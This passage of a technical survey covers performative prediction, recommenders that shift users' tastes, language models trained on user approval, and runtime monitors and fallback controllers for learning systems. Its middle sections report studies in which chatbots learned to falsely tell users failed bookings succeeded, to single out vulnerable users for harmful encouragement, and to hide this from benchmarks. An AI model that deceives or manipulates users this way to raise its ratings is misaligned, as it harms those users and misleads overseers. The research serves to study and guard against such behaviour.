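Even 210 deployments may be too many, because an organisation may release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a faster method for convex losses. Each deployment supplies a gradient, which rules out part of the remaining parameter space. After the last deployment, an offline calculation chooses the mixing weights. The number of deployments grows roughly as d·ln(1/τ) for d parameters and a tolerance τ. With 10 parameters and τ = 0.001, this is about 69, compared with a million for 1/τ², the rate for ordinary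 gradient descent on convex losses. Both figures leave out constants, and the first also leaves out logarithmic factors in d.

### The difficulty of finding one stable model

An organisation may not want to randomise, especially if it must explain why similar people got different predictions. Farina and Perdomo prove that it doesn't have to if ρ is at most 1. Their faster method finds a mixture of models, and averaging the parameters of those models gives a single stable model. Averaging fails in the threshold example, which has no finite ρ, because the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is 0.5, which makes every outcome 0.

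Finding a stable model becomes hard in general just above ρ = 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Such problems always have solutions, but computer scientists don't expect an efficient method of finding them. At a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases occur with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

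Finding the stable model can be hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. Without limits on the parameters, it would mean solving a set of linear equations. The difficulty is that each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, so the solver has to work out which parameters end up at a limit. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on unproved assumptions about complexity, that a developer who learns only by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. A stronger penalty on the parameters can bring ρ below 1, but they warn that it may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

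| Situation | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Retraining finds it | Easy to find |
| Strongly convex loss, bounded parameters, ρ clearly above 1 | Exists, but hard to find in general | Easy to find |
| Convex loss, responses that jump | May not exist | Easy to find approximately |
| Non-convex loss | May not exist | May not exist either |

The last row matters for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their weights. In their second paper, Farina and Perdomo give an example with the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the prediction θ moves away from the outcome z. If the outcome always equals the prediction, every deployed model has a loss of 1. Yet for any mixture of models, switching to one of 0 or 1 would appear to lower the loss by at least ¼. The guarantee for "any distribution map" therefore does not cover every learner, because it depends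 on a no-regret algorithm, and standard ones require a convex loss.

### Strong influence with a stable signal

The hardness results concern worst cases, and some strong influences have a simple structure. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers outcomes that equal a stable signal s(x), such as the quality of a video, plus b times the current prediction. Adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the squared loss turns retraining into

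next prediction = (s(x) + b·current prediction)/(1 + δ).

Retraining converges if b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any fixed amount of feedback. The predictions tend to s(x)/(1 + δ − b). Their size is usually wrong, but they rank the videos by quality, even if the platform affects watch time much more than quality does.

The ranking is correct only if b is the same for every video. Suppose video A has quality 1 and promotion doesn't increase how much people watch it, so b = 0. Video B has quality 0.6 but responds strongly to promotion, with b = 0.5. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1 for A and 1.2 for B, so the platform ranks the worse video first because it is easier to promote. Hardt's formulas cover such cases and show that the result need not follow the stable signal.

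Hardt also derives a way to estimate b from three consecutive models. In this model, b equals 1 + δ times the ratio of two successive changes in the prediction. The coin models 0, 0.2 and 0.24 change by 0.2 and then by 0.04. The ratio is 0.2, which is ε, and it gives the stable point as 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25 without further retraining. A developer who already keeps old versions can easily run this check, but it assumes that nothing else changed between releases.

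### People with memory

The estimate also fails if people respond slowly. Suppose borrowers in the coin example complete only a tenth of their response before each retraining. The first three models are then 0, 0.2 and 0.204, and the ratio comes out as 0.02, ten times too small. A developer could wrongly conclude that the model has little influence on borrowers.

The distribution map has no memory, so it leaves out such delays. For populations with memory, Brown and colleagues give conditions under which retraining still converges to a point near an optimal classifier. One way to define the optimum in this setting is by the long-term performative risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes this risk as the loss after a single model has stayed in place long enough for the population to settle, so a short trial of a new model can't measure it.

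Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret theorem to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. The learner's sequence of models is then stable in the sense that no fixed model would have done noticeably better, on average, on the data that the sequence produced. This standard is weak enough that the recommender from an earlier section meets it, even though its user's interest climbed to 201.

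### When the model chooses actions

In reinforcement learning, a model called a policy chooses actions in a series of states and learns from rewards. The standard theory treats the environment as a Markov decision process, in which fixed rules determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets those rules depend on the deployed policy. A policy is performatively stable if it is the best one for the environment that its deployment produces.

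Suppose an automated car can either push into a line of traffic or wait. Let p be the fraction of the time it pushes in. As p rises, other drivers become less willing to yield, and pushing in is worth 0.5 − p more than waiting. A policy trained while p = 0 always pushes in. Training on the resulting traffic then favours always waiting, so retraining alternates between the two. The reward is linear in p, so it lacks the curvature that the convergence theorem requires.

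Mandal and colleagues add a regulariser to restore the curvature and prove that retraining then converges if the environment doesn't respond too strongly. In the car example, subtracting p² from the reward makes the next p equal to 0.25 − 0.5p, so retraining converges to p = 1/6.

| Policy | p | Average gain over always waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, no penalty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stable, with penalty | 0.167 | 0.056 |
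| Optimal | 0.25 | 0.063 |

Without the penalty, the only stable policy has the car push in until it gains nothing by doing so, and other drivers face the most aggressive driving of the three. The penalty happens to improve the result here, but in general it changes the objective, so convergence does not show how well the policy performs on the original one.

In the first proof, the number of retraining rounds needed depends on the number of states, which makes the method impractical for large problems. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the proof to environments described by a limited set of features. When the learner has only recorded trajectories to work from, they also require the current policy's data to cover the relevant situations well enough, a condition related to persistent excitation. *Achieve Performatively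 Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that earlier work in this area all aimed at stable policies, which are generally suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. An optimal policy may score better partly because of how it changes people, as in the coin example.

### Models trained on their own outputs

A language model can affect its future training data without persuading anyone, because text it has written ends up in the next training set. Hardt treats this as another case of a stable signal. Let P* be the distribution of real text and Pₜ the distribution that the current model produces. If a share λ of the next training set comes from the model and the rest is real, a perfectly fitted new model reproduces the mixture:

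Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)P* + λPₜ.

The difference from real text is therefore multiplied by λ every round. With 10% real text, it halves about every 6.6 rounds. With no real text, the model does not change, so it keeps any errors it began with.

The difference shrinks much more slowly if the developer keeps all old data. Suppose each round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool. The difference then falls as t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. Early errors stay in the pool and dilute each new batch of real text. A developer who can tell the two kinds of text apart should keep the old real text and discard the old generated text.

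Hardt's equations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so they leave out sampling error, one of the main causes of model collapse, in which models gradually lose parts of the original distribution. If a model copies word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words, a word that makes up a thousandth of the text has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, in which case the model never produces it. The word can't return if later models train only on the previous model's output. If 100 of the 1,000 training words in each round come from the original text, it has about a 10% chance of returning each round.

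The "real" text must also be independent of the model. If half of it comes from people who pasted or closely imitated the model's output, the real share is 5% instead of 10%, and errors take twice as long to halve. Similarly, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, for generative models in general, retraining converges if generated data form a small enough part of the training set.

### Stability and harm

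A developer can check stability by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new model and seeing whether the new one does better on the same data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a model that passes this check to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no reason to doubt it. Checking optimality is harder, because data collected under one model generally don't show how people would respond to another.

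Neither stability nor optimality measures harm. Suppose a bank's forecast of the default rate affects the interest rates it charges. If the forecast is 30% or less, 10% of borrowers default. If it is 70% or more, 90% default, and in between the default rate rises linearly. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both correct and stable. Both also have the lowest possible squared loss, 0.09, so both are optimal. Retraining from any forecast below 50% leads to 10% of borrowers defaulting, and retraining from any forecast above 50% leads to 90% defaulting.

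In the threshold example, a lower loss even goes with a worse outcome. A prediction of 0 has the highest possible loss, but it leads to every student getting support and graduating, while nobody graduates under the optimal prediction of ½. A developer who cares about defaults or graduations has to measure them directly and set a separate safety requirement for them, such as a maximum default rate for any new model.

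## Checking whether the learner gains by changing people

The bank in the coin example lowered its loss partly by making borrowers easier to predict. A recommender can likewise make people's tastes easier to predict. Retraining then converges on a model that is accurate about the users it has altered. A developer can't detect this from convergence or accuracy, so they have to find out how much of the model's score comes from changes in its users, and whether the training process favours models that cause such changes.

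### Measuring the gain

A developer can separate what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering by randomly keeping some users on the old model for, say, three months. Suppose the old model predicted 60% of clicks correctly, and the new one predicts 70% among its own users but only 63% among those who stayed with the old model. Three points of the improvement then come from better prediction (learning) and seven from changes in the users (steering). News and seasons affect both groups, so they cancel out. But the old model has also shaped its users, so a third group without recommendations would make a cleaner baseline.

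The seven points might still be an accident. To find out whether training selects for them, the developer also needs to compare learners that can gain from changing their users with learners that cannot.

### Causing a shift and being rewarded for it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small experiments based on this comparison. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's behaviour changes its own data. There is an incentive for the shift if it would improve the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not find it even with unlimited capacity and training. Ordinary supervised training usually hides the incentive because each update reduces the loss on the current batch without accounting for the effect on later batches.

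In the first unit test, a learner can reduce its loss by changing what it has to predict. It predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero and variance 1, and its loss is the total squared error. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number at every step lowers that to about 1.25, because the error on the first disappears. However, this reduction comes one step after the prediction that causes it. Gradient descent passes the test because it responds only to the immediate 0.25 increase in loss, which moves the prediction back towards zero.

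Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another. The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. If noise pushes one learner's prediction above 0.5 for a while, its loss falls and the outer loop copies it. Large populations often failed the test, although the loss function had not changed.

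In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation shows that the learner is responding to later rewards anyway. Population-based training again produced failures, especially with large populations and frequent copying.

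Q-learning, which estimates each action's value from experience, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs even without an outer loop. An agent that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0, and to defect after defecting, which earns −½. Its records therefore make cooperation look better than it is. This happened only from starting conditions that the researchers had chosen to encourage it, so the result shows that the failure can happen, but 10 in 30 is not a typical rate.

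Context swapping, the remedy tested, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so doing this no longer raises its rank. Swapping cut the failures to near the baseline in both tests, although with 10 learners and copying at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

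The recommendation experiment had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small network learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, an outer loop that selected only for accuracy. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience shifted sooner towards a single type.

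The researchers had designed the simulation to guarantee some shift, so the informative comparison is between learners of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, learners with the outer loop caused more shift than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. A developer who tested only a weak prototype could therefore have concluded that the outer loop was harmless.

Context swapping did not help here because the copies of the audience became too different from one another. A learner moved from one copy to the next was poorly suited to its new audience. The same problem would arise on a real platform that rotated models between countries with different tastes.

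These were toy systems, and later researchers looked at learners whose incentive was not hidden. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a simulation of media recommendation in which standard Q-learning learned to shift users' preferences without any outer loop. This is less surprising than the 2020 result, because reinforcement learning normally counts future clicks as reward. The 2021 paper also argues that remedies for similar kinds of tampering do not work for this one.

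### How recommendations can move tastes

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give an equation for the users. A user's tastes p and an item q are both lists of numbers with length 1, and the affinity p·q measures how much the user likes the item. After each recommendation, the tastes become

p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η is the user's responsiveness. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. If the platform keeps recommending one item, the tangent of the angle between p and q shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. The table starts from an angle of 80 degrees, with η = 0.1.

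| Recommendations so far | Affinity for the item | Match with original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The platform chose an item that the user barely liked and ended with a perfect score. In this model, any item with positive affinity leads to the same result, and total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the platform runs. High ratings are therefore almost no evidence that the platform learned what the user wanted.

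*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* gives a formula for how far recommendations can separate people who started out alike. If opinions run from −1 to 1, the eventual gap between users whom the recommender steers to opposite sides is

2γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ).

Here γ is the weight of recommendations in forming an opinion, α is the weight of the original opinion, and ε is the share of recommendations from the other side. With equal weights and ε = 5%, the gap is 0.9. *The closed loop* (2018) notes that this gap does not depend on the users' original opinion.

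Dean and Morgenstern propose a different goal of keeping tastes where they began. Always showing the available item closest to the user's tastes fails because the user still drifts to it. Mixing items can work. If two items lie 30 degrees to either side of the user's tastes, showing each half the time makes their pulls cancel on average, and the user still has an affinity of 0.87 for both. Their proof requires a suitable range of items and users who become less responsive over time. The platform also has to know the original tastes, which is difficult because every recommendation made to discover them changes them.

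### Whose preferences should count

A recommender that kept everyone's tastes fixed would prevent normal changes, such as a teenager outgrowing old interests. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what a system should optimise when it can affect the preferences used to evaluate it. They extend the Markov decision process by letting the reward depend on the person's internal state h as well as on events. The system's actions can change h, and the same person can score the same action differently under different values of h.

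In the main example, Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories, and a system can show him some. Sceptical Bob rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he becomes a sceptic again. Suppose both versions of Bob rate doing nothing at 0. The table gives the total score for showing conspiracy theories at ten steps in a row.

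| Preferences that count | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Current, at each step | +800 | +1,000 |
| Final | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Reflective, if the sceptic is right | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Optimising **initial preferences** protects the sceptic, but if the believer began to have doubts, the system would bring him back to his belief. It can also make someone miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that optimised his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one.

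If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, the system converts him, because one bad step leads to nine good ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use this standard. Scoring every step by Bob's final preferences is even worse, since his initial objection as a sceptic never counts. Carroll and colleagues compare this second standard to training language models on people's ratings of finished replies, where flattery can raise the score in the same way.

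Reflective preferences are those that a person would hold after correcting mistakes and thinking carefully. They give a sensible answer here only because the analyst has already decided which Bob is right. If the example involved exercise, which Bob hates at first and later enjoys, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, yet many people would side with the later Bob. The analyst therefore cannot decide from the mathematics alone which preferences should have authority.

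Making the system short-sighted does not avoid the problem either. Converting Bob raises the system's total reward only if it counts at least three steps, so a shorter horizon protects him. But a short horizon encourages clickbait, because the click comes now and the loss of the user's trust comes later. Long horizons are dangerous too. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a permanent change in preferences raises the long-run average reward, a system optimising current preferences will cause that change once its horizon is long enough. A conversion that lost 10,000 points and then gained one point a step would make up the loss after about 10,000 steps.

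They compare eight standards and find that each either permits objectionable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. The most cautious standard allows the system to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, it allows the system only to do nothing.

### Language models trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such incentives affect a chatbot. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth, as a company might train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

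Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drinking, theft or violence if the user seemed to want approval. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after this training.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and treated the rest appropriately.

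So few gameable users are enough because the chatbot can learn to recognise them. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. It then raises the expected rating whenever the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, this requires a cue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among others. A profile describing someone as easily led could provide that, and in one version the chatbot learned to use the user's favourite colour. When the opening messages gave no clue, the chatbot had to judge from the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

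Targeting also makes the harm hard to see in average scores. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Even if every gameable user received harmful advice, a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of containing no harmful advice.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in safety data (up to 75% of the training set), improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations. The second, using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases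 that remained. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, even though the researchers had told the filter that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deception.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) partly replicated this work with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. The models again learned to treat the two groups differently, but the effect of size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84), but more when giving similar advice as a general assistant (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

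To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general assistant one feature at a time. Casting it as a therapist removed the positive link with model size. The pattern came close to the therapy result only when they also stated the user's vulnerability openly and removed the hints in the user's writing style. Larger models seem better at both heeding an explicit warning and exploiting a subtle cue. The three largest Qwen models showed no difference between the groups before training, so testing them then would not have revealed which would become harmful.

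The training method may explain some of the difference from the earlier results. Williams and colleagues chose the best of 160 conversations, while Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to each of two messages at each step. If a model produces a harmful reply 1% of the time, at least one will appear in 80% of rounds with 160 conversations, but in only about 10% of steps with ten replies. Safety training therefore offers more protection when a method draws fewer samples. The replication did not test filtering or a 2% minority, so only the original study supports those results.

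Neither study used real users or showed lasting changes in anyone's preferences. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback "gaming" instead of "tampering", because the chatbot mostly exploits the way people already give ratings. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) does report a more lasting effect. It found that manipulative framing by a language model changed people's behaviour, that some of the effect remained a week later, and that appeals to authority and emotion worked best. Together, these studies make it plausible that a learner could acquire an incentive to change people, but no experiment has followed the whole loop from live feedback to lasting change and back into training.

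Finding that a model is sycophantic also doesn't show that feedback training caused it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before that stage. Developers should therefore run the same tests before and after each round of feedback training, using conversations like those in the training data, and break down the results by type of user.

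### When influence is wanted

Tests of this kind can also penalise good behaviour. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) found that replies to moral questions that scored higher for social sycophancy also showed more receptiveness. Receptiveness is a way of engaging with other views that improves conversations between people who disagree. A model trained to avoid every sign of sycophancy might become worse at changing people's minds for good reasons.

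Some systems are meant to change people's behaviour. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which works by making drivers brake. If it warns of 100 crashes and drivers avoid 90 of them, only 10% of its predictions come true, so training it for accuracy would penalise it for preventing crashes. The alarm and the news recommender both change their own data, but the alarm is meant to prevent crashes, whereas the recommender isn't meant to make readers predictable.

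Teaching is harder to classify because the pupil's preferences also change. If every version of the pupil had to approve, a bored twelve-year-old could refuse to learn algebra. A more practical test is whether the learner's score could rise without the pupil getting what the teaching was meant to provide. For example, a tutor trained on pupils' ratings can raise its score by setting easy exercises and praising the answers. Scoring the tutor on an independent exam some months later removes most of that incentive, but it could still teach narrowly to the exam, and somebody has to decide what the exam should cover.

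How the learner changes people also matters. Krueger and colleagues do not want to stop good arguments or evidence from changing people's minds, and they point out that removing a reward for changing preferences is different from adding a reward for preserving them. A tutor with neither reward can explain why algebra is useful and let the pupil decide whether to like it.

Consent given in advance settles only some cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Weeks later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. If the assistant had spent those weeks soothing her worries about her health because this raised her satisfaction ratings, it would have good reason to give her new request less weight. If she had simply changed her mind, the assistant would have to choose between two sincere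 instructions from the same person.

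## Limiting updates and falling back when they go wrong

A designer who can't prove a learner safe, or remove its incentive to cause harm, can still limit its effects from outside. The designer can screen each update and reject the bad ones, hand control to a trusted controller near danger, correct individual actions, or allow only small, tested changes. These methods work without an understanding of the learner, but they require knowledge of the environment and usually a safe controller to start from.

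### Screening each proposed controller

In *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, Ng and Kim treat the learning algorithm as a black box. The environment is a known linear system, x′ = Ax + Bu + w. At each step the learner proposes a matrix of gains K, which sets the control to u = Kx, so x′ = Dx + w, where D = A + BK. If K never changes, the system is stable when every eigenvalue of D has magnitude below 1.

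The obvious screen accepts any K that passes this eigenvalue test, but that is a frozen analysis, and switching can defeat it. Take two matrices:

D₁ has rows (0.9, 0) and (10, 0.9).
D₂ has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9).

D₁ and D₂ each have 0.9 as their only eigenvalue, so either is stable if the learner keeps using it. But if the learner alternates between them, the state grows about a hundredfold every two steps. D₁ turns an error of 1 in the first variable into an error of 10 in the second, and D₂ then turns that into an error of about 100 in the first. Ng and Kim add that no general procedure can decide whether the state stays bounded, even when a learner switches between only two sets of gains.

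Their monitor uses the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The stretch of a product is never more than the product of the separate stretches. Requiring every D to stretch by less than 1 would guarantee stability, but it would also reject D₁ and D₂, which stretch some states tenfold before they shrink. Ng and Kim therefore apply the test to N steps at a time:

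1. Start with stable gains K₀, and choose N large enough that D₀ᴺ stretches by at most 1 − ε.
2. When the learner proposes new gains, calculate the resulting matrix D̂.
3. Check N products: D̂ with the last N − 1 matrices used, D̂² with the last N − 2, and so on up to D̂ᴺ.
4. Accept the proposal if every product stretches by at most 1 − ε. Otherwise keep the present gains.

The monitor checks N products before accepting new gains, because it may reject every later proposal and so keep those gains for any length of time. This ensures that keeping the present gains is always acceptable.

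By the theorem, bounded disturbances then produce a bounded state as long as the gains are bounded, whatever learning algorithm proposes them. In the proof, each block of N steps multiplies the effect of an old disturbance by at most 1 − ε, so the effects of all past disturbances add up to a finite total.

In the experiment with D₁ and D₂, N was 150 and ε was 0.1. Without the monitor, the state reached about 10¹⁰⁰ in 100 steps. The monitor kept the system stable by allowing a switch only about every 140 steps. However, a stable system can still have a large state, and the proof's bound on the state is more than 10¹⁵⁹ times the largest disturbance. Even with D₁ permanently in place, the noise in the experiment gives the second variable a standard deviation of about 160.

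The second experiment simulated a Boeing 747 whose learner estimated how noisy two sensors were and recalculated the gains to match. Occasionally an update overshot and made an estimated variance negative. From then on, the design software produced gains that made the aircraft ignore its sensors, and without the monitor the aircraft went into growing oscillations. The monitor rejected those gains and kept the aircraft stable, although nobody had designed it for this bug. But the aircraft stopped adapting, so an operator would need an alarm for repeated rejections.

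The monitor mainly hinders learners that change gains quickly. Ng and Kim prove that if a learner picks from a finite list of stable gains and switches rarely enough, a monitor with large enough N accepts all its proposals. The larger weakness is that the designer must know A and B. With two possible systems and N = 150, the monitor would have to check 2¹⁵⁰ combinations. A change of variables sometimes makes N = 1 sufficient, and finding that change amounts to finding one Lyapunov function that works for every case.

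### Handing over to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture lets an unverified controller run until the state nears a boundary, then switches to a simple, verified one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A computer can safely use a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify if it checks that the output is in order and runs a slow, verified program when the output is wrong or late.

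A monitor often can't tell whether a control command is correct, but it can check whether a simple controller could recover from the resulting state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller, which uses control laws developed for the older 747.

Suppose a plant follows dx/dt = x + u, where the control u can't exceed 2 in size and x must stay below 3 in size. The trusted controller pushes x towards zero as hard as it can, so u = −2 when x is positive. The Lyapunov function V = x² then changes at the rate 2x(x − 2), falling when x is below 2 and rising when x is above 2. The trusted controller can therefore bring x back towards zero only if V is below 4, well inside the safety limit of V = 9. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier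 Certificates*, use the term "recoverable region" for the states from which the trusted controller guarantees recovery.

The monitor must take over even earlier, because the learner may push outwards until the next check. It must take over at x = 1.62 if it checks every 0.1 seconds, and at x = 0.43 if it checks every 0.5 seconds. If it checks every 0.7 seconds, the learner can't safely have control at all.

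Recovery can also be slow. The trusted controller needs 2.3 seconds to bring the state from 1.9 down to 1, compared with 0.9 seconds from 1.6. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing designs for having no deadline for recovery.

The trusted controller can be much less capable than the learner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Simplex doesn't require the two to provide equivalent functions. But the trusted controller must run on time, and faults in the learner must not corrupt it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) runs the learning software and the safety-critical software in separate domains on one chip and isolates them with a hypervisor.

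In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers whether this could get adaptive controllers certified for aircraft. Engineers normally verify a controller against a model of the aircraft, then show that the software does exactly what the specification requires. An adaptive controller learns its model in flight, and its software isn't a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. Rushby thinks advanced control theory could solve the modelling problem, but the software problem would remain.

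Simplex suits adaptation that improves ordinary flight. An aircraft may have as many as 30 sets of gains for different conditions, and each set needs certification. With Simplex, a few crude controllers that need only be safe could provide the safe envelope, while an adaptive controller improves performance inside it.

Adaptive control is harder to certify for damaged aircraft, because certification would require assumptions about the damage, and Rushby considers it almost impossible to state useful ones. For example, a broken piece of a control surface might have come off cleanly or might still be flapping. Rushby also believes that automatic switching to an adaptive controller after damage is impossible to certify, and that pilots would never use a manual switch.

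Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may fail when physical damage changes the dynamics. If a fault changes the example plant to dx/dt = 2x + u, the trusted controller can recover only from states below 1. If the monitor still switches to that controller only when x reaches 1.62, the switch comes too late for recovery.

### Correcting individual actions

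A safety filter, like the one in Bajcsy and Fisac's framework, leaves the learner in control and changes only its unsafe actions. Let the plant be dx/dt = ax + u, and suppose x must stay at or below 1. The barrier function h = 1 − x is positive inside the safe set and zero at the limit. If the control always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0,

then h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. The state may approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Since dh/dt = −ax − u, the condition becomes

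u ≤ α(1 − x) − ax.

The filter applies the learner's control if it is below this limit, and otherwise reduces it to the limit. With several controls, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

Now suppose the learner has only an estimate â of a, and the estimate could be wrong by up to r. The filter has to allow for the worst case, which for positive x gives

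u ≤ α(1 − x) − (â + r)x.

The table uses â = 1 and α = 2, with u again limited to between −2 and 2.

| Possible error r | Permitted controls at x = 0.8 | Permitted controls at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to −0.4 | −2 to −1 |
| 0.5 | −2 to −0.8 | −2 to −1.5 |
| 1 | −2 to −1.2 | −2 only |
| 1.5 | −2 to −1.6 | None |

Learning reduces *r*, which enlarges the permitted set, but *r* must remain a valid bound at every moment as the estimate changes. If the initial *r* is above 1, the filter can't guarantee safety at the limit, so the designer must learn more about *a* before deployment.

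*Guaranteed and Safe Learning Methods*, by Makumi, Sweatland and colleagues, describes a version in which a deep network learns the plant's dynamics. In place of r·x, the condition contains the network's sensitivity to its weights multiplied by a bound on the weight error, plus an allowance for approximation error. The bound on the weight error falls exponentially to a floor, so the permitted set can grow. They prove that the safe set is forward invariant if the initial bounds are correct, the gains meet certain conditions, the control law is continuous and a permitted control exists at every relevant state. The designer must verify the last condition, which fails in the bottom row of the table. One example is a cruise controller whose network has 122 adapting weights, which is very small by modern standards.

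As in the earlier deep-network proofs, the error bound holds only while the state stays in a known region. This makes the argument circular here, because the filter can't keep the state in that region without the bound. In *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem with a control law that keeps the state in a larger region whatever the error bound is. They calculate the bound on that larger region, then use it to tighten the filter. The filter's guarantee doesn't depend on how well the learner performs, although they accept that separating safety from learning makes the control less than optimal.

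Restricting which parts of a model can adapt makes its uncertainty easier to calculate. *From adaptation to estimation* (Topcu and Thorpe, 2026) builds a model from fixed neural-network components and learns only how much weight to give each. The controller enforces the safety limits for every model consistent with the current estimate and its uncertainty. The paper reports that this controller was less conservative than one using a fixed robust model.

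### Blending in the safe action gradually

Abrupt interventions can interfere with learning. If a filter replaces several unsafe actions with the same safe one, they all produce the same outcome, so the learner gets no signal about which was closest to acceptable. Filters can also chatter near a limit, switching rapidly between corrections.

AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mixes the learner's action with a trusted controller's:

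action = (1 − λ)·(learner's action) + λ·(safe action).

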